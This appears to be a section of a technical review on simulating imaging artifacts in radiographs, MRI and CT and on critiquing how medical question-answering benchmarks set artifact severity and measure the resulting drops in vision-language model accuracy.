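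Adding noise after resizing can cause a larger error. A chest radiograph is often about 3,000 pixels wide, and many models shrink it considerably. Reducing it to 500 pixels by averaging 6-by-6 blocks cuts independent noise to a sixth, so the 5.5 gray levels of noise over the heart become 0.9. The detector's blur makes the real reduction somewhat smaller, but halving the usual exposure may still barely change the model's input. A tester who adds the 5.5 levels after shrinking the image therefore exaggerates the fault about sixfold. The noise should be added to the full-size image instead.

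### Turning the picture and turning the patient

"Rotation" can mean two unrelated faults. One is a display error in which the picture is turned in its plane, as when someone loads a film sideways. This moves the anatomy without changing how the organs overlap. Software can simulate it from the finished image alone, although doing so also leaves blank corners or crops the edges.

A patient can also stand or lie rotated about the long axis of the body. The X-rays then cross the chest at a different angle, which changes the projection itself. Radiologists check for this by comparing how far the inner ends of the two clavicles are from the spinous processes, the bony ridge at the back of the spine. The distances are equal when the patient is straight.

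If a point lies a distance x to one side of the ridge and z in front of it, turning the patient by an angle θ moves its shadow, for nearly parallel rays, to:

new x = x × cos θ + z × sin θ

If the clavicle ends are 2.5 cm to either side of the ridge and 12 cm in front of it, turning the patient 5 degrees puts one end 3.5 cm from the ridge in the radiograph and the other 1.4 cm. The shift depends on depth, which a radiograph doesn't record. Stretching or turning the picture can't reproduce this effect, because structures that overlap in the picture can lie at different depths and would have to move by different amounts.

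Rotating the patient also makes one lung look darker. If the beam crosses 2 cm less muscle on that side, about 49% more photons reach the detector. A model could mistake the dark side for a collapsed lung with air around it, or the pale side for fluid or pneumonia. The heart lies mostly in front of the spine and to the left, so its outline shifts and may look wider or narrower.

#### When the correct answer changes

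An artifact test normally keeps the reference answer from the clean image. For some questions, rotation makes that answer wrong or doubtful.

| Question | Picture turned in its plane | Patient turned about the long axis |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the patient's lungs contains the nodule? | Same answer | Same answer |
| In which part of the picture is the nodule? | Answer can change | Answer can change, because a nodule 10 cm in front of the axis moves 1.7 cm in a 10-degree turn |
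| Is the heart enlarged? | Same answer | Same for the patient, but the film may suggest otherwise |
| Was the patient facing straight ahead? | Same answer | Answer changes |

Heart size is the most awkward case. Radiologists divide the greatest width of the heart by the greatest inner width of the chest and usually call the heart enlarged if the ratio exceeds 0.5. A heart 14 cm wide in a chest 29 cm wide gives a ratio of 0.48. If rotating the patient widens the heart's shadow by 1 cm, the ratio becomes 0.52, and a model that measured the degraded film correctly would get the question wrong. Testers can report such questions separately, or also accept an answer that says the patient's position prevents a reliable measurement.

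Questions about left and right need careful wording when an image is rotated. After a half turn, the patient's left lung appears upside down on the viewer's left. It is still the left lung, but "the left side of the image" now refers to different anatomy. Mirroring the image is worse because the heart then points to the wrong side, as in the rare condition dextrocardia. Software for varying training images often offers mirroring alongside rotation, so a tester should make sure mirroring is off.

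#### Projections from CT and real rotated films

Simulating rotation requires depth information, which a radiograph lacks but a chest CT has. The forward projection used to simulate CT artifacts can also produce a radiograph from the CT. Projecting each slice from one angle gives one row of the image, and stacking the rows gives the whole chest. Changing the angle by 10 degrees is equivalent to turning the patient by 10 degrees. A more accurate version projects the whole volume with rays that spread from a single point, as in a real X-ray tube. The tester then converts the attenuation to photon counts, adds noise, and applies a radiograph's gray scale.

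These pictures differ slightly from ordinary chest films. Patients usually lie on their backs with their arms raised for a CT, which changes the position of the shoulders, diaphragm and heart. Thick slices also leave visible steps along the ribs. The clean baseline should be the straight projection of the same CT, so that it shares these differences with the altered version. A radiologist can also use the CT to confirm where a nodule is or how large the heart is, regardless of how they appear in the projection.

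Real rotated films don't look artificial, but they rarely come with a straight version unless a technician notices the poor film and repeats it. Zhu and colleagues collected 100 pairs of poor and repeated films from MIMIC-CXR, in which motion, underexposure or bad positioning had prompted the repeat. They kept only exposures taken within 30 minutes of each other in the same projection, and radiologists checked the pairs. They also discarded pairs whose fields of view overlapped too little, which probably removed some of the worst positioning errors.

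Retakes come closest to a natural paired test, although the patient may breathe in more deeply the second time. To study rotation, a tester would have to pick out the rotated films, for example by measuring the clavicles. There are at most 100 pairs across all the faults, which could help check a simulation but could hardly reveal a drop of a few points.

### Motion blur

If a body part moves during the exposure, its shadow blurs over a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the exposure time. At 100 mm per second and 10 milliseconds, the blur is 1 mm, or about 7 pixels on a detector with 0.14 mm pixels. A short exposure therefore reduces motion blur, as a fast camera shutter does. Xu and colleagues suggest the opposite, that an X-ray is highly sensitive to even small movements because the exposure is instantaneous. Motion blur is more of a problem with weak portable machines, which need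 longer exposures.

To simulate motion blur, the tester averages copies of the image shifted along the direction of movement. The averaging should use photon counts rather than finished gray levels, because the detector adds up photons while the patient moves. Averaging seven copies cuts the image's pixel noise to about 38% of its original level, so the result is too smooth unless the tester adds noise back.

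The blur length should be checked against how fast a patient could plausibly move. A 15-pixel blur on an image shrunk to 500 pixels corresponds to about 13 mm of movement, which would require the patient to move at 1.3 meters per second during a 10-millisecond exposure.

Blurring the whole image evenly simulates a patient whose entire body moves together. Breathing is more common, and it blurs the diaphragm and lower ribs but leaves the spine sharp. To simulate breathing, the tester can blur only those two areas, and should leave the side marker and any printed text sharp.

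### Scatter and grid patterns

Scattered photons, which darken the bands around metal in CT, also spread a haze over radiographs and reduce contrast. Suppose 1,000 photons per pixel come straight through normal lung and 900 through a nodule, a difference of 10%. If another 1,000 scattered photons per pixel reach the detector in both areas, the totals are 2,000 and 1,900, and the difference falls to 5%.

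Processing can stretch the contrast back to 10%, but the scattered photons also add noise. The nodule still differs from the lung by 100 photons, while the random variation has risen from 32 to 45. For this nodule, scatter lowers the contrast-to-noise ratio as much as halving the exposure would.

A simple simulation of scatter blurs the photon image over several centimeters, scales the blurred copy, and adds it to the original along with the noise of the extra photons. The original already contains some scatter, so the result represents a thicker patient or a missing grid. Compressing the gray scale alone reproduces the haze but not the noise, so it is a much milder test.

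An antiscatter grid is a set of thin lead strips in front of the detector that absorbs photons arriving at an angle, and it can leave faint lines in the picture. If the grid has 4 strips per millimeter and the detector has 5 pixels per millimeter, the pixels are too coarse to record the strips properly, and the picture shows a false pattern of 5 − 4 = 1 stripe per millimeter. To simulate the lines, the tester can multiply the photon image by a weak wave with the right spacing before adding noise. Shrinking the picture may then remove the stripes or make them broader, depending on the resizing method, so the resizing should match the hospital's and the model's software.

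A tilted or off-center grid also blocks useful photons, often more on one side than the other. The simulation multiplies the photon image by a smooth gradient, then adds the extra noise expected from the lower photon count. A side that receives a quarter of its usual photons should have twice the relative noise, even if processing evens out the brightness.

### What the benchmarks apply to radiographs

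| Benchmark | Changes to radiographs | Match to real faults |
|---|---|---|
| RobustMed-Bench | Patient movement | A real fault, but the description includes streaks, which are more typical of CT |
| MedFM-Robust | Scatter, exposure variation and grid patterns, plus 12 changes used for every kind of image | Names the right faults but gives no formulas for them |
| MedQ-Deg | Picture rotation and shift, brightness, gamma, contrast, Gaussian noise, low resolution, motion blur and Gaussian blur | Motion blur is reasonable for whole-body movement, while the exposure changes leave out photon noise |

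MedFM-Robust (Cui et al.) has the most relevant list of image changes. Its "exposure variation" could be a change in brightness or a loss of photons. The difference is large, and a tester would have to check the code to find out which it is. The 12 general changes include rotation, but it is applied to the finished image.

MedQ-Deg simulates no fault specific to radiographs. Liu and colleagues present their brightness shift as over- or underexposure and their gamma curve as variation in sensor gain or automatic exposure control. On a digital system, processing would normally correct most of the resulting change in brightness. Their Gaussian noise represents thermal noise from the detector's electronics, which is usually a smaller problem than photon noise and doesn't vary with the anatomy. They describe Gaussian blur as optical defocus, although a radiograph is made without a lens. The size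 of the X-ray source and the spread of light in the detector do cause a slight blur.

In the benchmark's "motion interference" category, 91% of cases across all image types are rotated in-plane, and the rest are shifted horizontally or vertically. None are blurred, so the category's radiograph results show how models handle rotated or shifted images. Radiologists reviewed every degraded image for severity and relevance to the question, but their published reasons for discarding a case don't include a change in the correct answer. Any question about a location in the image would need that check.

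## Setting severity and checking simulations against real scans

A faint simulated ghost may not affect a model's accuracy, while a strong one may lower it to chance, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret unless readers know how severe the artifact was. Testers set severity by a physical quantity such as dose, by how similar the degraded image is to the clean one, or by radiologists' judgment.

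### Physical settings

Physical settings have units that hospital staff would recognize, such as a quarter of the usual dose or a 5-degree turn of the head. They also let readers compare the severity scales of different studies, which readers couldn't do from the words "mild" and "severe" alone. *Res-MoCoDiff*, a study of software that removes motion artifacts from brain MRI, disturbs 7, 10 or 15 lines of k-space for its minor, moderate and high levels, with movements of up to 7 degrees and 5 mm at all three. In *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction*, Wang, Klug and colleagues (2025) varied the movement itself. Their mild level has one head movement of up to 5 degrees, and their severe level has three of up to 15 degrees, with smaller random shifts in the other directions.

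However, the same setting can degrade images by very different amounts. In MRI, the effect depends on whether the patient moves while the scanner is recording the center of k-space, and in CT it depends on the patient's size. Olsson, Millward and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data*, used TorchIO's random motion to simulate either 5 or 10 movements in brain scans and found that image quality did not fall steadily as the number of movements rose. If a tester had labeled these severity levels 1 and 2, a model might have scored the same on both for reasons unrelated to its robustness.

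Physical units also don't let us compare severity between different artifacts. For example, we can't tell from the numbers alone whether scanning at a quarter of the usual dose is worse than the patient nodding by 10 degrees.

### Matching images by SSIM

Cui and colleagues tried to make their 40 perturbations comparable by giving each severity level a target range of SSIM, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. The ranges are 0.90–0.98 for level 1, 0.80–0.89 for level 2, 0.70–0.79 for level 3, 0.60–0.69 for level 4 and 0.50–0.59 for level 5.

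The software sets the strength of each perturbation by binary search. It applies the perturbation at a medium strength and measures the SSIM. If the image is still too similar to the original, the software tries a strength halfway between that one and the maximum. If the image is too different, it goes halfway toward the minimum. It repeats this until the SSIM falls in the target range, then saves the setting for reuse.

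Some perturbations never reach level 5, so the search stops after a fixed number of attempts. An average over all perturbations at level 5 may therefore include some that are milder than the label suggests. A saved setting can also produce a different SSIM on another image, because images vary in texture and in the amount of black background. Testers who use this method should publish the SSIM each image reached.

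SSIM compares small patches at the same position in two images, x and y:

SSIM = [ (2·μx·μy + C1) × (2·σxy + C2) ] / [ (μx² + μy² + C1) × (σx² + σy² + C2) ]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, and σxy is the covariance between the two patches, which is high when they have the same pattern. C1 and C2 are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images. The score for the whole image is the average over all patches. Cui and colleagues don't give their patch size, but 11 by 11 pixels is common.

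### Why equal SSIM is not equal harm

Suppose the only important finding in a 512-by-512-pixel CT slice is a 10-by-10-pixel nodule, and an artifact erases it but changes nothing else. An 11-by-11 patch overlaps the nodule at 20 × 20 = 400 of about 260,000 positions, or 0.15%. Even if the SSIM fell from 1 to 0 at all 400, the average would fall by only about 0.0015. Despite the missing nodule, the image would be too similar to the original to qualify for level 1.

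Rotating the same slice by 3 degrees doesn't remove any findings, but it moves a point 200 pixels from the center by about 10 pixels, nearly the width of a patch. SSIM then compares different pieces of tissue and can fall sharply. Cui and colleagues include rotation, scaling and translation among the perturbations they calibrate this way.

The formula gives similarly uneven results for brightness and noise.

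| Change to an 8-bit image | Area measured | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule of 10 by 10 pixels erased | Whole slice | About 0.9985 |
| Image darkened by 20% | Patch of tissue | 0.95 |
| Image darkened by 55% | Patch of tissue | 0.56 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 7 gray levels | Perfectly smooth patch | 0.54 |
| The same noise | Patch with a standard deviation of 30 gray levels | 0.97 |

Darkening by 55% and the noise in a smooth patch would both count as level 5. A model could undo most of the darkening by rescaling the image, but it couldn't recover a faint lesion from the noise. Noise of 7 gray levels is about 11 HU in a soft-tissue window 400 HU wide, which is ordinary for an abdominal CT. The slices that Chen and colleagues simulated at a tenth of the dose had an average SSIM of 0.44, which is below the range for level 5.

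SSIM doesn't closely match people's judgments of motion either. Wang and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between SSIM and a human ranking of brain images with real motion. Their own measure, MoMRISim, compares features from a neural network instead of pixels. It reached a rank correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking for moderate and severe motion. But they trained MoMRISim on simulated head motion, so it isn't a ready-made scale for CT noise. It also measures how bad the artifact looks, not whether a lesion is still visible.

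A tester who has an outline of the lesion can calculate SSIM for the lesion alone. The erased nodule would then score close to 0 instead of 0.9985. SLAKE includes such outlines.

### Asking radiologists

Liu and colleagues set the severity levels in MedQ-Deg by showing three board-certified radiologists each artifact over a continuous range of strengths. The radiologists marked the strength at which diagnostic features remained intact (L1) and the strength at which diagnosis was hard but still feasible (L2). L0 is the clean image. The project page labels L1 "moderate" and L2 "severe."

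Unlike degrees or SSIM, these levels relate directly to what the scan is for. But Liu and colleagues used one pair of thresholds for each type of artifact, and whether a diagnosis is feasible also depends on the disease. Noise that hides a small liver lesion may leave a broken hip obvious, so a single L2 for CT noise will be too harsh for some questions and hardly noticeable in others.

The distance between the levels is also arbitrary. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy falls faster from L1 to L2 than from L0 to L1, and call this a "cliff effect." L1 is defined as the strength at which diagnostic features are intact, so a small loss there is unsurprising. The steeper fall afterward may partly reflect where the radiologists set the two levels. Showing a real cliff would require plotting accuracy against a physical quantity, such as the photon count, at many more than two strengths.

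After adding the artifacts, Liu and colleagues asked three radiologists to review every degraded image with its question. The radiologists discarded an image-question pair if the artifact had destroyed the features needed for the answer, or if the question could be answered from the text alone. They also discarded pairs with poor original images, artifacts that don't occur in that type of imaging, or L2 images that looked the same as the clean version. In total, they removed about 8.3% of the pairs.

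This review improves the questions but also changes the size of the drop. Removing ruined images makes the average drop smaller, and removing L2 images that still look clean makes it larger. The published drops therefore describe the filtered set and may differ from the drop a hospital would see if it lowered the dose for every patient.

### Keeping the correct answer correct

The reference answer has to remain correct after the tester adds the artifact. If noise has erased a nodule, "no nodule is visible" accurately describes the degraded image, but the scoring program will mark it wrong.

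Suppose an artifact makes 15 out of 100 four-option questions impossible to answer from the image. A perfect reader would get the other 85 right and guess about 4 of the remaining 15 correctly, for a score of about 89%. That 11-point drop comes entirely from lost information. Hospitals should care about this loss as well as about models that fail on readable scans, but the first problem calls for repeating the scan and the second for improving the model.

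Sometimes the answer changes even though nothing is hidden, as when rotating the patient makes the heart look wider. Degrading an image also changes the correct answer to a question about how good the image is. MedQ-Deg may include such questions, since it has 28 degraded cases in a category called "image quality grading."

The best check is to have radiologists answer the questions from the degraded images without seeing the clean versions or the reference answers. Liu and colleagues' reviewers had to judge whether L2 images differed visibly from the clean ones, so they presumably saw both. Someone who has seen a lesion in a clean image can find it more easily in a noisy one, so the reviewers may have kept some questions that a fresh reader couldn't answer. A few hundred randomly chosen pairs would be enough to estimate radiologists' accuracy to within several points, and the result would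 show how much of a model's drop was avoidable.

### Measuring agreement between readers

Liu and colleagues don't report how often their three radiologists agreed, or whether one objection was enough to remove a pair. The final benchmark contains 20,588 degraded cases, so each radiologist must have judged at least that many. At ten seconds per case, this would take each of them about 57 hours, and they are unlikely to have stayed consistent throughout.

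A benchmark should report the severity thresholds each reader chose, in physical units, because an average can hide serious disagreement. Three radiologists who set L2 for low-dose CT at 8%, 10% and 12% of the normal dose largely agree on what L2 means, but three who choose 5%, 10% and 40% do not.

For decisions to keep or discard a pair, the percentage of agreement can be misleading because readers keep most pairs. Two readers who each discarded 8.3% at random would still agree on 85% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

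kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the readers agreed on 90% of pairs, kappa would be only 0.34, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With three readers, a tester can report kappa for each pair of readers or use Fleiss' kappa, which covers all three.

Another option is to compare images two at a time. Wang and colleagues' first two authors did this for 24 brain scans with real motion, judging which of each pair had worse artifacts. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every scan a score s such that:

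P(A looks worse than B) = exp(sA) / ( exp(sA) + exp(sB) )

The scores ranged from −0.44 to 2.42, so the model predicts that a judge would pick the worst scan over the mildest about 95% of the time. Radiologists could put ghosts, noise and metal streaks on one scale the same way, by choosing which image in each pair would be harder to diagnose from. This would take a lot of time, since even 24 images make 276 pairs.

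### MedQ-Deg's realism check

Radiologists can agree on the severity of a simulated artifact even if it looks nothing like a real one. Liu and colleagues therefore compared their simulations with 2,000 real degraded images.

They processed 2,000 simulated and 2,000 real images with BiomedCLIP, the medical image encoder that Taifour and colleagues used for CT. They then plotted the results with t-SNE, which reduces long lists of numbers to points on a plane and is designed to keep similar items close together. The simulated and real images overlapped within each type of imaging.

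This is weak evidence that the artifacts are realistic. The overlap may only mean that the encoder groups MRIs together, degraded or not. Liu and colleagues don't describe a comparison with clean MRIs, which might land in the same place. A t-SNE map can also hide consistent differences because it discards most of the information in the original numbers. BiomedCLIP is a particularly poor choice for checking metal streaks, since its output hardly tracked their severity in Taifour and colleagues' test. A stronger check would be to have radiologists try to tell real examples of an artifact from simulated ones, using scans from the same hospital.

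The other check compared the models' rankings on simulated and real images, using mild and severe versions of each. Only a few models with neighboring ranks swapped places, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the simulated scores reliably predict rankings on real images.

Even if models rank in the same order under simulated and real artifacts, their scores could drop by very different amounts. Suppose three models score 70%, 60% and 50% on clean images. If the simulated artifact lowers each score by 5 points and the real one lowers each by 20, the ranking stays the same, but the simulation underestimates the drop by three quarters.

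Rankings would probably stay similar under almost any moderate artifact, because the models differ more in general ability than in robustness. Their accuracies on clean images range from 43% to 74%, while none of them loses more than 9 points at L2. The ranking on clean images might therefore have predicted the ranking on real scans as well as the simulated ranking did. Comparing the models' drops in accuracy, rather than their accuracies, would be a better test of the simulations.

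The paper gives neither accuracy for the real cases nor their source, so readers can't make that comparison. It also describes GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 as dominating the rankings, but InternVL3-78B is first at all three levels in its main accuracy table. The ranking check may have covered fewer models or averaged the scores differently.

### Scans of the same person with and without motion

Measuring a real drop requires a clean and a degraded scan of the same person. *DIMA* (2025), a paper on correcting motion in brain MRI, calls such pairs exceptionally rare, especially outside the brain. The largest set in the table below is MR-ART, from *Movement-related artefacts (MR-ART) dataset* (2022). Nárai, Hermann and colleagues made it by asking volunteers to nod on cue. *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024) describes two smaller sets.

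| Collection | People | Scans of each person |
|---|---|---|
| MR-ART (Nárai and colleagues) | 148 healthy adults | One still, one with 5 nods, one with 10 nods |
| PMoC3D (Wang and colleagues) | 8 healthy adults | One still and at least three with motion, including raw k-space |
| Copenhagen set (*Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation*) | 22 healthy adults | Four types of MRI, with and without nodding or shaking |
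| Cardiff set, not public (same source) | 9 healthy adults | One type of MRI, with and without several kinds of motion |
| IN-SCANNER (*DIMA*) | 25 people | One still, one with motion |

The 25 people in the last set may not have had any disease. *DIMA* calls them "patients", but it also uses that word for the healthy volunteers in MR-ART.

Even deliberate movement is hard to standardize. The amount of damage varied widely among MR-ART volunteers given the same instructions. Nárai and colleagues had two neuroradiologists rate the scans as good, medium or unusable for diagnosis without knowing whether the person had moved. The two practiced together on 100 other scans, but only one of them rated each scan in the dataset, so we can't tell from the ratings how well they agreed.

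#### Simulated motion against real motion

Olsson and colleagues used MR-ART to check TorchIO. They simulated motion on the still scans and compared the results with real scans of the same people nodding. They compared measures of image quality and how well six programs could outline the cerebral cortex. TorchIO's original random motion was too harsh. The average overlap with the outline from the still scan was 0.15 lower than with real nodding, on a scale from 0 to 1.

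Olsson and colleagues then modified the software to match the volunteers' instructions. The simulated head now nodded at regular intervals without turning sideways, and the artifacts spread in the scanner's actual phase-encoding direction. This reduced the average difference to 0.03, with the simulated artifacts now milder than the real ones. The improvement is large, but they chose the 15-degree nod empirically because nobody had recorded how far the volunteers moved. The average error in signal-to-noise ratio worsened, from 0.2 with the original software to −0.7 with the modified version.

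Wang and colleagues found a difference in the other direction. They took eight real scans with severe motion and eight simulated ones that looked about equally bad, then ran the same motion-correction software on all of them. A human judge compared each real result with each simulated one. In 75% of the 64 comparisons, the real scan clearly had more artifact left, and in the rest the two were similar. Their simulation moved the head as a rigid object and left out the pulsing of the brain and the magnetic field changes that head motion causes.

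This experiment had only 16 scans and one judge, and vision-language models don't try to correct motion before answering. It still shows that two images can look equally degraded but give different results when software processes them. Together with Olsson and colleagues' results, it also means testers can't use one correction factor to convert drops on simulated artifacts into drops on real ones.

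#### Using the pairs to test vision-language models

Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4o three views of each brain from their scans and asked it to grade the motion from 0 to 3, averaging its answers over five runs. The grades agreed only weakly with a human ranking. GPT-4o sometimes gave good grades to images that correction software had smoothed so much that anatomical detail was missing. The study tested whether the model could judge an artifact, but not whether the artifact changed its answers about anatomy or disease. Cheng, Xu, Liu, Cui and their colleagues did measure drops in question-answering performance, but they all used simulated artifacts.

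MR-ART would allow a direct comparison of simulated and real motion. A tester could align each person's three scans, export the same slice from each, and ask identical questions about them. The tester would also add simulated motion to the still slice, then compare how much each model's performance drops with simulated and real motion. Because alignment slightly blurs an image, all the slices should go through the same resampling. Some of the still scans may also contain mild motion. Wang and colleagues found faint ripples in one of their own reference scans, and a corrected version of a scan with mild motion looked cleaner than the reference in places.

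The volunteers were healthy, so this test could show whether motion makes a model report disease that isn't there, but not whether it makes the model miss real disease. If each person had one question and 15% of the answers flipped, the 95% margin of error on the drop in accuracy would be about 6 percentage points. PMoC3D is too small to measure drops in accuracy, but its raw data is useful for checking a simulator.

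Testers should also count the scans that their software fails to process. *Investigating the impact of motion in the scanner on brain age predictions* used MR-ART to test a model that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. Twenty-seven scans failed quality checks, and the researchers excluded everyone with a failed scan. If severe motion caused many of those failures, these exclusions would make motion look less harmful.

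Pairs are harder to collect for CT because a second scan means more radiation. The low-dose scans in the Mayo Clinic collection are simulated, so they can't independently show that such simulations are realistic. Researchers can scan a phantom, an object with the density of human tissue, at any dose without harming anyone. Comparing these scans with simulated ones would check the noise and streaks but not a model's diagnoses. For radiographs, Zhu and colleagues found 100 pairs of poor and repeated films from real patients in MIMIC-CXR.

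Hospital archives may contain similar MRI pairs. Nárai and colleagues cite a study in which 19.8% of clinical MRI examinations included a sequence repeated because of motion. If hospitals kept the spoiled scans, testers could ask a model the same questions about both versions, including questions about diseases that healthy volunteers don't have.

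## How question answering degrades under each artifact

Three studies supply most of the published figures on how individual artifacts change a model's answers about scans. RobustMed-Bench, by Xu and colleagues, lists the accuracy of five models under six artifacts, so it is the best starting point for comparing MRI, CT and X-ray. Cheng and colleagues ask the models only whether a scan is normal or diseased, but they show which kind of mistake the models make. MedFM-Robust, by Cui and colleagues, applies 40 degradations and gives its main results as averages. A fourth benchmark, MedQ-Deg, reports results by family of artifact.

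### The three designs

RobustMed-Bench takes 1,500 questions and their images from SLAKE: 707 about CT, 343 about MRI and 450 about X-rays. Xu and colleagues add low-dose noise or missing-view stripes to the CT slices, motion, banding or aliasing to the MRI slices, and patient movement to the X-rays. They score the fixed-option questions by accuracy and the free-text questions by ROUGE-1, a word-overlap measure, on a scale from 0 to 100.

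The models are OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and GPT-4o-Mini, two open general-purpose models (InternVL-3-9B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B), and Lingshu-7B, the medical model trained on SLAKE. Xu and colleagues then repeated the image tests with Qwen2.5-VL alone on 2,681 four-option questions from OmniMedVQA.

The benchmark contains several severity levels, but the results give only one value per artifact, without the dose, number of views or amount of movement used. It is therefore fair to compare two models under the same artifact, but a difference between two artifacts may only reflect which one the researchers made stronger.

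Qwen2.5-VL's SLAKE percentages across the six artifacts are consistent with 61 MRI, 132 CT and 72 X-ray questions, about half of the fixed-option set. The other questions may have been used to prepare the artifact-correction method evaluated in the same table. With only 61 MRI questions, each is worth 1.6 points, so small drops on MRI mean little.

Cheng and colleagues used 200 brain MRI images and 200 chest X-rays, half normal and half showing disease, plus a set of retinal scans. They used TorchIO to add noise, motion and bias fields, and they also cropped and rotated the images. Their "weak" artifacts partly obscure an image but leave it interpretable, while the "strong" ones make a reliable diagnosis impossible. They tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 11B, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP, which only gives a probability for each category. They read every written answer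 and classified it as normal, abnormal, a note about poor image quality, or a refusal, and counted the last two as wrong.

MedFM-Robust tests LLaVA-Med, MedGemma, MedGemma-1.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash. Twelve of its degradations apply to any image and 28 are specific to medical imaging. None of the three studies includes a general-purpose model released in 2026, so their results may not apply to current flagship models.

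### MRI: aliasing, banding and motion

Aliasing did by far the most damage of the three MRI faults in RobustMed-Bench. The table shows accuracy on fixed-option questions.

| Model | Clean | Banding | Aliasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 80.33% | 72.95% | 54.10% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 74.59% | 74.59% | 59.02% |
| InternVL-3 | 77.05% | 74.59% | 59.84% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 77.05% | 75.41% | 54.10% |
| Lingshu | 91.80% | 88.52% | 56.56% |

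On clean images, the best and worst models are 17 points apart. Under aliasing, all five score within 6 points of one another, a little above the 50% that guessing would give if every question had two equally likely answers. On that assumption, aliasing removed between 63% and 86% of each model's advantage over guessing. Lingshu had the largest drop, 35.24 points, mainly because it started highest.

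For comparison, LLaVA-Med scored 55% on SLAKE's fixed-option questions when Kahl and colleagues trained and tested it without images. That figure covers other types of scan too, but it suggests that the aliased slices gave these models little information beyond the question. Free-text answers also got worse, with Qwen2.5-VL's ROUGE score falling 60%, from 45.95 to 18.36.

Xu and colleagues attribute the drop of 16 to 35 points to overlapping anatomy, which destroys the overall structure of the image, whereas the other artifacts affect details. This is plausible, but the drop also depends on how much of the body they folded over, which the paper doesn't specify. If the tip of the nose overlaps the back of the head, most questions about the brain can still be answered from the image. If a third of the abdomen overlaps the rest, a technician would usually repeat the scan. Without knowing the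 amount of overlap, it is hard to tell how well the result applies to scans used in a hospital.

Repeating the test on OmniMedVQA supports the general finding. Aliasing reduced Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 73.62% to 48.77%, removing about half of its advantage over the 25% expected from guessing.

Banding lowered accuracy on SLAKE by less than 4 points for four of the five models. GPT-5-Mini's accuracy fell 7.38 points, or nine questions out of 122. Xu and colleagues call GPT-5-Mini the most robust of their models because its accuracy fell least under missing-view CT and typing errors. Its MRI results don't support that as a general ranking, since it had the largest drop under banding and the second largest under aliasing.

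Motion reduced accuracy by similar amounts across models. GPT-4o-Mini lost 4.10 points, InternVL-3 5.74, Qwen2.5-VL 6.56 and Lingshu 7.37. No single drop is strong evidence. InternVL-3's, for example, amounts to seven questions and could be chance if enough answers changed in both directions, from right to wrong and from wrong to right. However, Qwen2.5-VL also lost 4.91 points on OmniMedVQA, where the percentages are consistent with 326 questions, so a real loss of around 5 points is fairly plausible at this benchmark's motion strength. GPT-4o-Mini did worse on free text than its accuracy suggests, losing 28% of its ROUGE score under motion.

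#### Higher accuracy and more missed tumors

In Cheng and colleagues' brain tumor test, average accuracy was 64.5% on clean images, and weak artifacts lowered it by 3.34% in relative terms, or about 2 percentage points. The average drop was small partly because some models scored higher on degraded images.

The rows below use BiomedCLIP as an example. The first two come from Cheng and colleagues, and the third follows from them because half the scans were normal.

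| BiomedCLIP on brain MRI | Clean | Weak noise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.0% | 80.1% |
| Tumor scans called diseased | 95.0% | 78.2% |
| Normal scans called normal | 59.0% | 82.0% |

The noise made BiomedCLIP miss about 17 more tumors per 100 diseased scans, but it also reduced false alarms by about 23 per 100 normal scans. Accuracy therefore rose by 3 points, so reporting accuracy alone would hide the increase in missed tumors.

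BiomedCLIP may still separate scans with tumors from scans without them as well as it did before the noise was added. If the noise lowered the predicted probability of a tumor by a similar amount in every scan, fewer scans would cross the cutoff, and the model would miss more tumors while raising fewer false alarms. Lowering the cutoff could then correct the problem. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, would show whether this happened.

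Cropping also helped. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 73.9% on cropped brain images, a relative gain of 13.3%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that cropping removed empty background and made the tumor a larger part of the picture. If so, cropping is a poor example of an image fault in this dataset, where brain lesions tend to be large and central. It is a useful preparation step there, though it would be harmful if it removed the lesion.

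GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9% in relative terms when the researchers added a bias field. They suspect a change in refusals, which count as errors. Some models answered more questions on scans with weak artifacts than on the original scans, so GPT-4o may have scored higher by answering more questions, without reading the scans any better.

The reported p-values for these changes, many below 0.001, deserve some caution. Cheng and colleagues resampled their images 1,000 times and ran a t-test. If the test treated the 1,000 resamples as separate observations, almost any difference would appear significant, even though resampling adds no information to the original 200 images. The confidence intervals, which extend about 5 points either side of each accuracy, are a safer guide. They suggest that BiomedCLIP's 3-point gain could easily be chance, while its detection of 17 fewer tumors per 100 is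 harder to dismiss.

### CT: missing views and low dose

The CT results vary more between models than the MRI results do. All figures in the table except the clean accuracy are drops.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, missing views | Accuracy, low dose | ROUGE, missing views | ROUGE, low dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 79.64% | 1.43 | 0.35 | 6.45 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 70.71% | 5.00 | 2.85 | 5.67 | 6.87 |
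| InternVL-3 | 75.71% | 11.42 | 7.14 | 12.77 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.93% | 13.22 | 7.57 | 13.09 | 9.54 |
| Lingshu | 78.57% | 1.43 | 2.86 | 15.32 | 4.54 |

Of the 280 fixed-option questions, the net loss in correct answers when views are missing ranges from 4 for GPT-5-Mini and Lingshu to 37 for Qwen2.5-VL. A net loss of four could be chance, even if no answer changed from wrong to right. The losses of InternVL-3 and Qwen2.5-VL are too large to be chance. Both models scored within 6 points of GPT-5-Mini on clean images, so clean accuracy was little help in predicting how much more they would lose.

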